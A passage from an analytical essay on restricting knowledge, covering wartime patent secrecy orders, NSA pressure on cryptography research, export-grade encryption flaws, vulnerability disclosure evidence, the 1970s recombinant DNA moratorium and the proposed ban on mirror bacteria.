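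Among non-contractors, secret patents from 1945 received about 1.65 times as many citations as those from 1940, after adjusting for the year of filing. But secrecy mainly affected whether a patent received its first one or two citations. Gross found no effect on the chance of receiving more than that, so later inventors seem to have built on the most influential inventions despite the secrecy. This eases the earlier worry that a restriction might cause most of its harm by suppressing a few exceptional results.

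The loss was also temporary. Patents with shorter secrecy were more likely to be cited by inventions filed three or four years later, but the difference faded after that. Gross's estimates support the conclusion that, for a few years, fewer people built on the more modest inventions of owners outside the war effort. This is a smaller loss than he suggested in a summary for general readers, where he wrote that the policy "may have wiped out a full generation of follow-on invention".

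The patent office did not print citations until February 1947, which leaves a serious gap in the citation data. Gross therefore also traced 561 new word stems, such as the root of a new chemical name, that first appeared in the titles of non-contractors' patents. Stems from secret patents filed in 1940 spread less than other new stems, but those from 1943 and 1944 did not. This result agrees with the citation data, though fewer than 100 of all the new stems in the study came from secret patents.

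### The Du Pont catalogues

A secrecy order could also keep a product off the market, particularly when selling it would reveal how it was made. Gross tested this using the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer and the firm with the most secrecy orders. He took 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles and searched for them in the 1938, 1944, 1946, 1949 and 1955–56 editions.

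About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in the catalogue, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared, which suggests a delay of a few years at most.

The test covers one company, and it can't show why the terms were missing. Du Pont may have held back its own products or been unable to license and sell those of other companies. The earlier version says the result came mainly from other companies' patents, since only 12 of the terms from Du Pont's own patents had been secret. It also says Du Pont may have sold some of the products under less revealing names. Even if the products were missing, customers may have found substitutes.

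### Did the secrets stay secret?

The orders had drawbacks, but Gross found evidence that they also kept inventions secret. He tracked new terms from the titles of wartime patents through the full text of public patents and books that Google has scanned, for each year from 1935 to 1955. If secret inventions had leaked, these terms should have spread during the war.

Before 1945, terms from secret patents were no more common than terms from public ones. In 1945, the use of terms from secret patents, such as "radar" and "penicillin", jumped in both sources, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. In the scanned books, terms from patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such jump.

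The timing fits the end of the orders well, but other kinds of secrecy ended at about the same time. The government had also classified its own research, and Gross treats the orders as one part of this wider system. Some words would have spread in 1945 whatever the patent office did. "Fission", another of his examples, became famous with the atomic bombs that August. Comparison with the reviewed-but-public patents cannot rule this out, because officials had judged those inventions less sensitive, so the end of the war gave people less reason to write about them.

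Published books also do not show what foreign intelligence services knew. A spy could have obtained a secret design without its name appearing in print. The evidence shows that the inventions stayed out of public view, as the orders intended, but not how much harm this prevented. H in the earlier formula is still unknown, although it was surely well above zero in a war that depended heavily on technology.

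### How far wartime results apply in peacetime

The war affected both sides of this comparison. Total patent applications fell by nearly half by 1943 as firms turned to military production. An owner with many secrecy orders had probably been working on the more military part of its field, and might have left that work in 1945 even without the orders. If so, Gross's first comparison exaggerates the harm.

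Other conditions may have limited the harm. The government was paying for research in many of the same fields, and most people could expect the secrecy to end with the war. Firms might respond more strongly to a permanent policy, because they would have less reason to wait. The types of technology with the most secrecy orders grew quickly after 1945, which suggests that total invention did not suffer much. But they had also been growing quickly before the war, and Gross says the lack of a clean comparison group rules out a firm conclusion.

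Peacetime evidence comes from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which made the policy permanent. The act limited each secrecy order to one year but allowed unlimited renewals, and it gave inventors a right of appeal. *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2023) studied patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders the government later lifted. Some of the technology was plainly military, such as explosives, but a 1971 government list of technologies considered for restriction also included solar generators and computer-aided design.

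Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the study examined the older patents that secret patents had cited. It matched these with similar older patents that public inventions had cited and that had received the same number of citations by the date of the secrecy order. If secrecy did no harm, later inventors should have continued to build on both groups equally.

When a secrecy order lasted at least three years, the older patents behind the secret invention received about 1.35 fewer citations than their matches while it was in force, a shortfall of about 41% relative to the average of 3.3. The shortfall was 45% when the count extended to five years after publication, so the lost citations did not return soon after the order ended. A statistical model better suited to counts gave lower figures, 29% and 33%.

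Secrecy orders of less than a year had no detectable effect. This is a useful check because the patent office at that time published nothing until it granted a patent, which usually took about two years, so a short order hid nothing that would otherwise have been public.

The effect was also stronger among firms that were not defence contractors. Contractors knew most about secrecy orders and had the most reason to avoid the patent system, so if inventors had kept inventing but stopped filing for patents, the decline should have been largest among them. De Rassenfosse and colleagues conclude that people invented less. The method depends on the matched patents being alike in everything but secrecy, and the 40% figure measures lost work around particular inventions, not a fall in invention as a whole. Some of the missing inventors may have worked on something else.

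Both studies found an effect in the same direction, although the second looked at a period outside a world war. The secrecy orders it covers were also much rarer. Between 2005 and 2015, the patent office issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

Orders have since become more frequent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's figures, lists 45 new orders in fiscal year 2020, 125 in 2023 and 356 in 2024. At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 were in force. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gives a later, unofficial figure of 6,543.

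These totals combine different kinds of restrictions. Some orders only prohibit export and allow disclosure for ordinary business, while others require an inventor to store the application securely and tell nobody, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. In 2024, 145 of the new orders were the export type. Most of the inventions seem to have military uses, but the Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government had not released its current criteria, so outsiders could not tell how broadly the policy applied.

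A few secrecy orders fall on private inventors who had no government support. There were 21 such orders in fiscal 2013. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought they might violate the constitutional protection of free speech, but it knew of no inventor who had tested this in court. Compensation is possible but uncertain. In 2014, two inventors, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, sued over an order, and they settled the next year for $63,000.

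## Limits on cryptography research and on disclosing security flaws

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had long dominated encryption research, but in the 1970s university researchers and private inventors began working on it too. American officials responded with secrecy orders, conditions on grants, review before publication and export controls. In April 1978 the patent office put secrecy orders on two encryption devices, but it withdrew both within about six months after public protests.

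### The dispute over public cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones, so published research on encryption can help with one task and hinder the other.

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, warning that presenting cryptography papers at its planned symposium could violate arms export law, which covered encryption. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). The IEEE went ahead with the symposium. Faculty advisers presented some students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally, and the government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research,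 citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received one of the two secrecy orders. He faced prison and a fine if he disclosed the principles of his device to anyone but federal agents. The patent office gave no reason or end date for the order, and it did not mention that he could appeal under the Invention Secrecy Act.

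The other order covered a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners had designed for citizens' band and marine radio. Several companies had shown interest in it, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. Inman requested this order himself. He chose to "err on the side of national security", according to an NSA document quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

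Supporters of restraint argued that publication could help foreign governments adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, notice weaknesses in their own, or learn something useful against American codes. Codes also stay in use for decades. In 1982 some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030, so one theoretical advance could shorten the life of many machines.

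Wallerstein also describes a danger in too much secrecy. Businesses increasingly depended on electronic records, which criminals or foreign agents might alter, and strong commercial encryption was one defence. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) cites a 1982 report's broader warning that controls on science could weaken American technology enough to harm security.

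The dispute then moved to research grants. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that two proposed projects would seriously damage security if their results were published openly. The applicants were Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA encryption system. Inman suggested that they ask the NSA for money instead.

The NSF funded both, but with conditions. Adleman had to report any result that might need classification and delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest's grant arrived in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letters.

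### Voluntary review before publication

In 1980, a nine-member group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel began looking for a compromise. It considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers but rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

The group recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The NSA could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even then, neither the author nor the journal would have to comply.

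Davida, a member, wrote the only dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It raised security concerns about two, and in both cases everyone involved accepted the outcome. The scheme therefore seems to have done little direct harm to research, though nobody counted the papers that researchers toned down or never wrote. What it achieved is also unclear. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through while a journal was already considering it. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review note that called for legislation, concluded that the voluntary system had failed.

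Wallerstein left open whether the scheme would suit other fields, but he pointed out that cryptography was unusual. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency used cryptography daily and understood the work. Few other sciences have both a research community that small and a reviewer with that much expertise.

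### Two secrets compared

Intelligence agencies and companies also kept discoveries of their own secret. Two from the early 1970s had very different consequences.

Ordinary ciphers require both parties to share a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that need because anyone can encrypt a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realised in 1970 that this was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, essentially the same one that Rivest, Adleman and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1977.

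GCHQ made little use of the discovery and kept it secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. The NSA accepted that they had seen no secret material, though an internal history shows that the agency regarded their technique as classified.

Public-key methods now protect everyday purchases and logins on the web, so keeping them secret permanently would have been a great loss. The delay was only a few years because academics were free to rediscover the idea. Secrecy was probably not the only reason GCHQ neglected these methods, since they were slow on the computers of the early 1970s.

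The other secret was a powerful code-breaking method, now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM's designers knew of it by 1974 and built the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to resist it. The American government adopted this cipher as a public standard in 1977. The NSA, which had tested the design, asked the designers not to discuss what they had learned. Shamir and Eli Biham rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that the company had known about it.

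People who used DES were protected for all those years without knowing why. Designers of other ciphers had no such help, and FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, proved weak against the method. The secrecy also made outsiders suspicious, because they could see that the NSA had influenced the design but couldn't check its reasons. Some of that suspicion was fair, since the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was adequate, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days by trying keys one after another.

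IBM could build its defence into a widely used product without revealing the reasoning behind it, whereas nobody outside government could benefit from GCHQ's discovery until someone published it. Secrecy is therefore likely to do less harm when the people who keep the secret also make the product that needs protecting and are willing to fix it.

### Export limits and Bernstein's challenge

The law on arms exports stayed in force after the disputes of the 1970s. It classed strong encryption as a munition, so anyone exporting it needed a licence, and officials could treat publishing it online as export.

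Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper describing it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. A prior restraint is an official veto before publication, which American courts rarely allow.

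In Bernstein's case, a federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is protected speech, and a panel of appeal judges found in his favour in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Pressure from software companies that were losing foreign sales helped to change the policy, and Bernstein's challenge may have helped too. The case left no binding appellate decision on whether the government may require a licence to publish code.

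### Weak encryption that outlived the rules

The export limits weakened security in a way that became apparent only in 2015. In the 1990s, American companies could sell encryption software abroad only if it used keys of 512 bits or fewer (PKI Consortium, 2015), so many programs included a weak "export-grade" mode alongside the strong one. The weak mode remained in much software after the rules changed, even as computers became fast enough to break it.

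Researchers at INRIA, Microsoft Research and IMDEA announced a flaw called FREAK in March 2015. It allowed someone who controlled the network between a browser and a website to make them use export-grade encryption even though both supported stronger encryption. A second flaw with a similar effect, Logjam, became public that May.

University of Michigan researchers found that 36.7% of the 14 million websites with browser-trusted security certificates were exposed to FREAK. Most of the exposed sites appeared to belong to content delivery networks, companies that host copies of other firms' pages, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015). Because a few companies ran so many of these sites, repairs were quick, and the share had fallen to 6.5% by a later scan. Among the million most popular domains, the share started lower, at 9.6%, but fell only to 8.5%.

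*Imperfect forward secrecy*, the paper that presented the Logjam flaw, found that 8.4% of the million most popular domains were vulnerable. The main browsers responded by refusing the short keys.

These figures measure how many sites were exposed, but nobody knows how many attackers took advantage. Software makers share the blame, since they had fifteen years to remove the weak mode. But the mode existed only because of the export limits, which were meant to weaken foreign users' encryption but exposed American users too. An assessment made in 2000, when the rules were relaxed, would have missed this harm.

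### How disclosure changes patches and attacks

Researchers who find a flaw like FREAK have to decide whom to tell and when. Some favour full disclosure, publishing the details at once even if no patch exists. They argue that users can take precautions and that publicity forces the maker to act. Others reply that full disclosure helps attackers exploit the flaw while users are still defenceless.

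The main evidence on patch speed comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), in which Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that disclosing a flaw made a software company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The cost of bad publicity may be one reason, since a separate study by Telang and Wattal found that software companies lost market value when someone announced a flaw in their products.

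The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software evidence, plotted how long flaws went unpatched and found that the curve contradicted the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. An unadjusted curve can mislead, however, if people tend to report the most serious flaws privately and makers fix serious flaws first. The 2010 estimate adjusts for such differences, so it is the better guide, but its accuracy depends on how well severity was measured.

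Faster patches are worth less if disclosure also brings more attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied this in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure* (2006) using honeypots, computers set up to attract attackers. Since a honeypot has no ordinary users, almost any traffic to it is suspicious.

They recorded traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to the known signatures of attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. At any given time, each flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched. The table gives two estimates of how attacks per machine per day changed when a flaw moved from one status to another. The first compares that change with the change for flaws whose status stayed the same, as in difference-in-differences. The second is a regression that controls for fixed differences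 between flaws.

| Change in status | Comparison of changes | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Secret to published, no patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| Published to patched | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Secret to published and patched together | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Both methods suggest that publishing a previously secret flaw attracts attacks, with or without a patch. They give different results for what happens when a maker patches a flaw that is already public. A further model, which accounts for the time since publication and since the patch, suggests that attacks on such a flaw drop sharply when the patch appears and then rise slowly. When a patch is the first public sign of a flaw, attacks jump and then decline.

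Attackers seem to learn from patches, since they can compare the old software with the new and see what changed. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was announced with a patch, compared with 40 days when there was no patch.

The theory in the same paper shows that more attacks do not always mean more harm. If a share n of computers has the flaw and a share θ of users has installed the patch, a random attack succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). In an invented example, half of all computers have the flaw. If a fifth of users have installed the patch, 100 attacks produce 40 break-ins. If disclosure doubles the attacks to 200 but four fifths of users install the patch, the number of break-ins falls to 20. The result depends on how fast users install the patch, and Arora and colleagues cite evidence that many are slow.

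Their estimates are fragile, and the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws, and honeypots miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation. In the time-based model, the estimated drop after a patch is about 31 attacks per machine per day, which is hard to believe when the average in every category was below one.

The sample is also limited because it came from a database of published flaws, so even the "secret" ones were eventually disclosed. It leaves out flaws that would have stayed unknown forever, which are the strongest argument for silence. However, the honeypots recorded attacks on some flaws as much as 453 days before publication, so keeping a flaw from the public did not always keep it from attackers.

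A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure with more limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target systems, and it raised the risk of an early first attack. According to a Temple University summary, apparently of the same study, the total volume of attacks did not change. Attackers acted sooner and then moved on. Full disclosure therefore does the most damage in the first weeks, when the fewest users have a patch.

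### Telling the maker first

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise that aims to protect users in those first weeks. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, then publishes it once a patch is ready or a deadline has passed. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero allows 90.

The deadline matters because the maker does not bear all of its customers' losses, so it has reason to take longer to patch than they would like. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models how a public body should set a protected period when the maker decides how soon to patch in response. In an earlier version of the model, neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure was best. A short enough period makes the maker patch sooner, but one that is too short leaves users exposed without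 a fix.

Coordinated disclosure restricts publication only mildly. The restriction ends on a known date, the people who can fix the flaw learn of it first, and the researcher eventually publishes. Wartime inventors had none of these assurances. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that finding and disclosing flaws was not worthwhile, because software did not become noticeably safer as a result. If he was right, a better deadline would not make disclosure worthwhile.

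Coordinated disclosure also depends on makers having time to read reports, and AI has made that harder. The free data-transfer program curl runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports he received were worthless AI-generated text. Only about 5% of all reports that year described a real vulnerability. In January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports, to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

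AI tools find real flaws too. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. If tools like these spread, makers will receive more valid reports as well as more bad ones, and a small volunteer project may not be able to deal with them all before the deadline. The tools may also write some patches, but someone still has to check that each patch works and get users to install it.

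Attackers can use the same tools, which makes a long deadline riskier because someone else is more likely to find the flaw before the deadline passes. They could also study new patches faster, which would shorten the 16 days that Arora and colleagues measured. The curl figures and the contest don't show whether this is happening, because neither measured what attackers were doing. For this reason, some AI developers have restricted who can use models with strong cyber skills, which gives defenders a head start before anyone has reported a particular flaw.

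## Scientists' own moratoria: recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

The cryptographers accepted voluntary review under pressure from a government agency. Biologists had gone further in 1974 by asking one another to stop certain experiments before any government demanded it. In 2024, other biologists called for a lasting ban on creating mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist.

### The Berg letter

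Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. Bacteria that take it up copy it whenever they divide, and may make the protein it encodes. Researchers expected to keep using *E. coli* for this work. Invention and Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* says it could be described as the best-understood species in the world, but it also lives in the human gut. People feared that a strain carrying tumour-virus genes or antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory and spread, and nobody knew how likely this was.

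Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had postponed his own experiment with a monkey tumour virus before he convened a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. The group's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* that July. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the group asked all researchers to put off experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue.

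Many scientists protested, but every laboratory observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Compliance was easier because few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed it. The letter also called for an international meeting to decide what should follow, so nobody had to give up an experiment permanently.

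### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

In February 1975, about 150 scientists and several lawyers met at Asilomar, in California. They agreed that most of the experiments postponed during the seven-month moratorium could resume under containment that matched the estimated risk. Riskier work needed a more secure laboratory and a weakened strain of bacteria that would die outside it. A few experiments stayed off limits.

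In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that defined four levels of laboratory, from P1, an ordinary bench, to P4, a sealed facility like those for the deadliest pathogens. The NIH made the guidelines a condition of its grants, which left private companies free to ignore them.

Some people who lived near the laboratories were not satisfied with the scientists' agreement. Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in July 1976 the city council halted research at that containment level and above for three months, then extended the halt. A review board of local residents questioned scientists on both sides and recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, so the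 halt did no obvious lasting damage.

Evidence from these years suggested that the risk was lower than Berg's group had feared. Infectious disease specialists concluded in 1977 that inserting foreign DNA would not turn the standard laboratory strain into an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists then exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus and found that infection was rare. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the start of 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. As a funder revising its own guidelines, the NIH could act much faster than Congress, which took 38 years to correct the Delaney Clause. This supports Marchant and Pope's preference for rules that are easy to amend.

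### The race to make human insulin

People with diabetes in the 1970s injected insulin from pigs and cattle. Bacteria with the human insulin gene could potentially make an unlimited supply of human insulin, and several teams were competing to produce it.

Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to clone the natural human insulin gene, which the guidelines allowed only under high containment. In September 1978 the team went to England to use a laboratory at Porton Down, the centre of Britain's biological defence research. After weeks of work there, the researchers found they had cloned the rat gene instead, apparently because material from their earlier experiments had contaminated the samples.

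Genentech, a California company that Boyer had co-founded, used synthetic DNA, which fell outside the guidelines. Chemists at the City of Hope medical centre built the DNA to match insulin's known structure. On 6 September 1978, at about the time Gilbert's team was starting work in England, the company announced that bacteria had produced human insulin. American regulators approved the insulin for sale in 1982.

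The rules hindered the Harvard team more than its rival, but they were not the only reason it lost. The City of Hope chemists specialised in synthetic DNA and had already used it to make a smaller hormone in 1977. Contamination could have spoiled the Harvard experiment in any laboratory. It is also hard to argue that the rules delayed insulin for patients, because the winning team never needed a P4 laboratory.

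In the earlier ledger, Gilbert's trip was displacement with r, the relative risk of the displaced work, below 1, because the work moved to a more secure laboratory abroad. The exemption for synthetic DNA is harder to judge. Bacteria would make the same hormone from a synthetic gene as from one taken from human tissue, but DNA from tissue might include an unnoticed virus gene, whereas chemists knew the whole sequence of a synthetic gene. The exemption therefore rewarded a method that was arguably less risky.

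### Whether the pause was a mistake

James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the Berg letter but later called the pause a mistake. In his view, scientists had no evidence of danger and brought years of needless regulation on themselves by raising the alarm. Berg continued to defend the pause. He thought the public came to trust the research because the scientists who stood to gain most from it had been the first to point out the risks.

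The moratorium lasted seven months and covered only part of the field, which limits how much delay it could have caused. The guidelines lasted much longer. They probably most hindered research into tumour viruses, which Berg's group had singled out and which stayed under strict containment until the end of the decade. Some of that work might have helped cancer research. No one appears to have measured the loss against a comparison group, and one would be difficult to find because scientists in every country observed the moratorium.

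The evidence on whether the moratorium earned public trust is no better. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none, which fits Berg's view that self-restraint prevented harsher laws. But scientists also lobbied hard against the bills, and new evidence of low risk helped them. Events in Cambridge fit Watson's view better, since the city council acted two years after scientists had announced that their own experiments might be dangerous. The moratorium itself probably did little harm, but it is uncertain whether it earned the trust that Berg claimed. Watson's complaint applies more strongly to the guidelines than to the moratorium.

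### Stich on freedom and catastrophe

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought that both sides relied on bad arguments. One of these, which Stich (1978) describes in *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, is that scientists should have complete freedom to pursue any inquiry. He replies that the right to inquire must have limits, because complete freedom would allow a researcher to study a couple's married life in their bedroom without consent, or to give preschool children massive doses of plutonium.

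This refutes the absolute claim, but Stich notes that defenders of the research rarely made it and that opponents mostly raised it to rebut it. He considers a weaker principle more plausible, under which society protects inquiry unless the expected harm of allowing it far exceeds the expected harm of banning it. He does not say how large the difference should be, which is what people usually disagree about.

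The opposite argument is that all such research should stop, because even a low-risk experiment could conceivably create an unstoppable germ, the worst possible outcome. Stich answers that the same reasoning would forbid almost all science, because any new chemical might be an uncontainable poison. A ban could also lead to disaster if, for example, the climate changed suddenly and people starved for lack of crops that the research would have made possible.

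He takes a more cautious version seriously: society should stop an activity unless it has good assurance that the probability of disaster is very low. But he objects that this rule ignores benefits. Saying that causing harm is worse than failing to do good does not answer the objection, because what counts as causing harm depends on what would normally happen. If research would normally continue, a ban harms the patients whom the research would have saved, but if it would not, the research harms those who die in an accident.

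Stich thinks that people can still estimate the risk, because an epidemic requires a chain of events. Someone has to make a dangerous bacterium, and it has to escape, survive in nature and compete successfully with other microbes. The probability of an epidemic is the product of the four probabilities:

P(epidemic) = P(made) × P(escapes) × P(survives) × P(competes)

Each probability has to assume that the earlier events have happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that they are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, which multiply to 1 in 100 million. Experiments can measure escape and survival fairly directly, so someone who distrusts the other two figures can set both to 1 and still get an upper limit of 1 in 10,000.

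This method is better than arguing only that an epidemic is possible, but a small risk per experiment adds up. If laboratories repeated the experiment 10,000 times at the upper limit of risk, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 63%. The measurements also have to apply to the dangerous organism, and tests on a weakened strain provide little evidence about a hardier one that nobody has made.

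Stich also rejects the proposal to stop research whose results someone might later misuse. He argues that nobody can predict which research will produce dangerous knowledge, and that it is odd to trust institutions to prevent a discovery but not to prevent its misuse. The second argument is weaker. Such selective trust could be reasonable, because a ban on research may only need to stop a few laboratories that depend on grants, whereas preventing misuse means stopping everyone who could copy the result.

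### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness.

Scientists were attracted to the idea of mirror bacteria before they became alarmed by it. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation and settled on mirror bacteria as a compelling one, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. There had already been isolated warnings, such as a 1992 letter to *Science*, cited by Smith (2025) in *Opening remarks*, which noted that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life.

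Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published a full analysis in December 2024, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, a *Science* article with a 299-page technical report. The 38 signatories included researchers who had hoped to create mirror bacteria. They argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and so might fail to detect or clear a mirror infection in people, animals or plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to consume them. The signatories could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

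The scientists also doubted that laboratories could safely contain mirror bacteria. Accidents happen even in the most secure facilities, and once someone had made a weakened strain, others could remove its safeguards. They thought that creating mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would bring limited benefits, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living organism.

This is a stronger argument than the one Stich dismissed. The signatories give specific reasons to expect harm and consider the drawbacks of a ban. Stich said that no serious scientist would give laboratory bacteria a high chance of competing well in nature, but they argue that mirror bacteria might do so because they would have so few enemies. Their rule is nevertheless close to the cautious principle that he took seriously: no one should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that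 the dangers are not extraordinary. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, two of the signatories, Adamala and Glass, describe themselves as defenders of free research who are making an exception.

The evidence is indirect because no mirror bacterium exists to study. Zhu (2025) notes that some molecules in bacteria, including complex sugars, vary more in handedness than proteins or DNA, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than its isolated parts. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

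### Where to draw the line

Adamala and colleagues proposed forbidding research that aims to create mirror bacteria. They also proposed preventing the production of a complete mirror genome, or of a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell, and suggested considering whether to monitor purchases of some materials. They recommended no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs or other research, and wanted most work on synthetic cells of normal handedness to continue.

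Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China builds mirror molecules, considers limits on basic research premature. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, but a living cell needs hundreds to thousands of different components. Companies and universities are developing dozens of mirror molecules as possible drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly and they provoke a milder immune response. Zhu also suggests using mirror molecules to store data and break down plastic.

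Most of these uses need only molecules, so the proposed line would still allow them. The difficult case is a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the structures in cells that build proteins, and Zhu has been trying to make a simplified mirror version since 2016. He expects it would greatly speed up the search for drugs. But at a workshop in September 2025, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, because it could provide a route to self-replication. According to the proceedings, the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), others thought major obstacles might remain after a mirror ribosome, and one participant thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

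Zhu's objection is strong if the ban starts at mirror ribosomes, because it would delay useful chemistry to prevent a later step that might never become feasible. He compares such limits to banning molecular cloning long before anyone had produced recombinant insulin. Biologists did halt part of that field four years before Genentech announced that it had made recombinant insulin. But that halt was short, and a ban on mirror ribosomes might last for decades.

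Zhu also objects that restrictions could hinder defensive work, since more knowledge of mirror molecules could lead to tools for detecting mirror organisms or to enzymes that break them down. Adamala and colleagues would permit research on detection, immune responses and countermeasures, provided that nobody made mirror bacteria or the key components for them. They expect such defences to give only limited protection, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, also treat countermeasures as a limited fallback. The proposed limit therefore seems to hinder little defensive work as long as single enzymes stay legal. A ban on mirror ribosomes could hinder more by making such enzymes slower to produce.

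The two sides also disagree about when to act. Zhu would wait until someone assembles a self-replicating cell of normal handedness from natural parts, and thinks this would still leave time for regulation. Kalra and colleagues want governments to start on laws and treaties now because these take so long. Waiting makes sense only if getting from a normal cell to a mirror cell would take longer than negotiating the rules, and nobody knows how long either would take. Acting too early would burden some chemistry for a few years, while acting too late could be irreversible. That favours early action on mirror bacteria themselves, though not necessarily on every step towards making them.

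### The position in 2026

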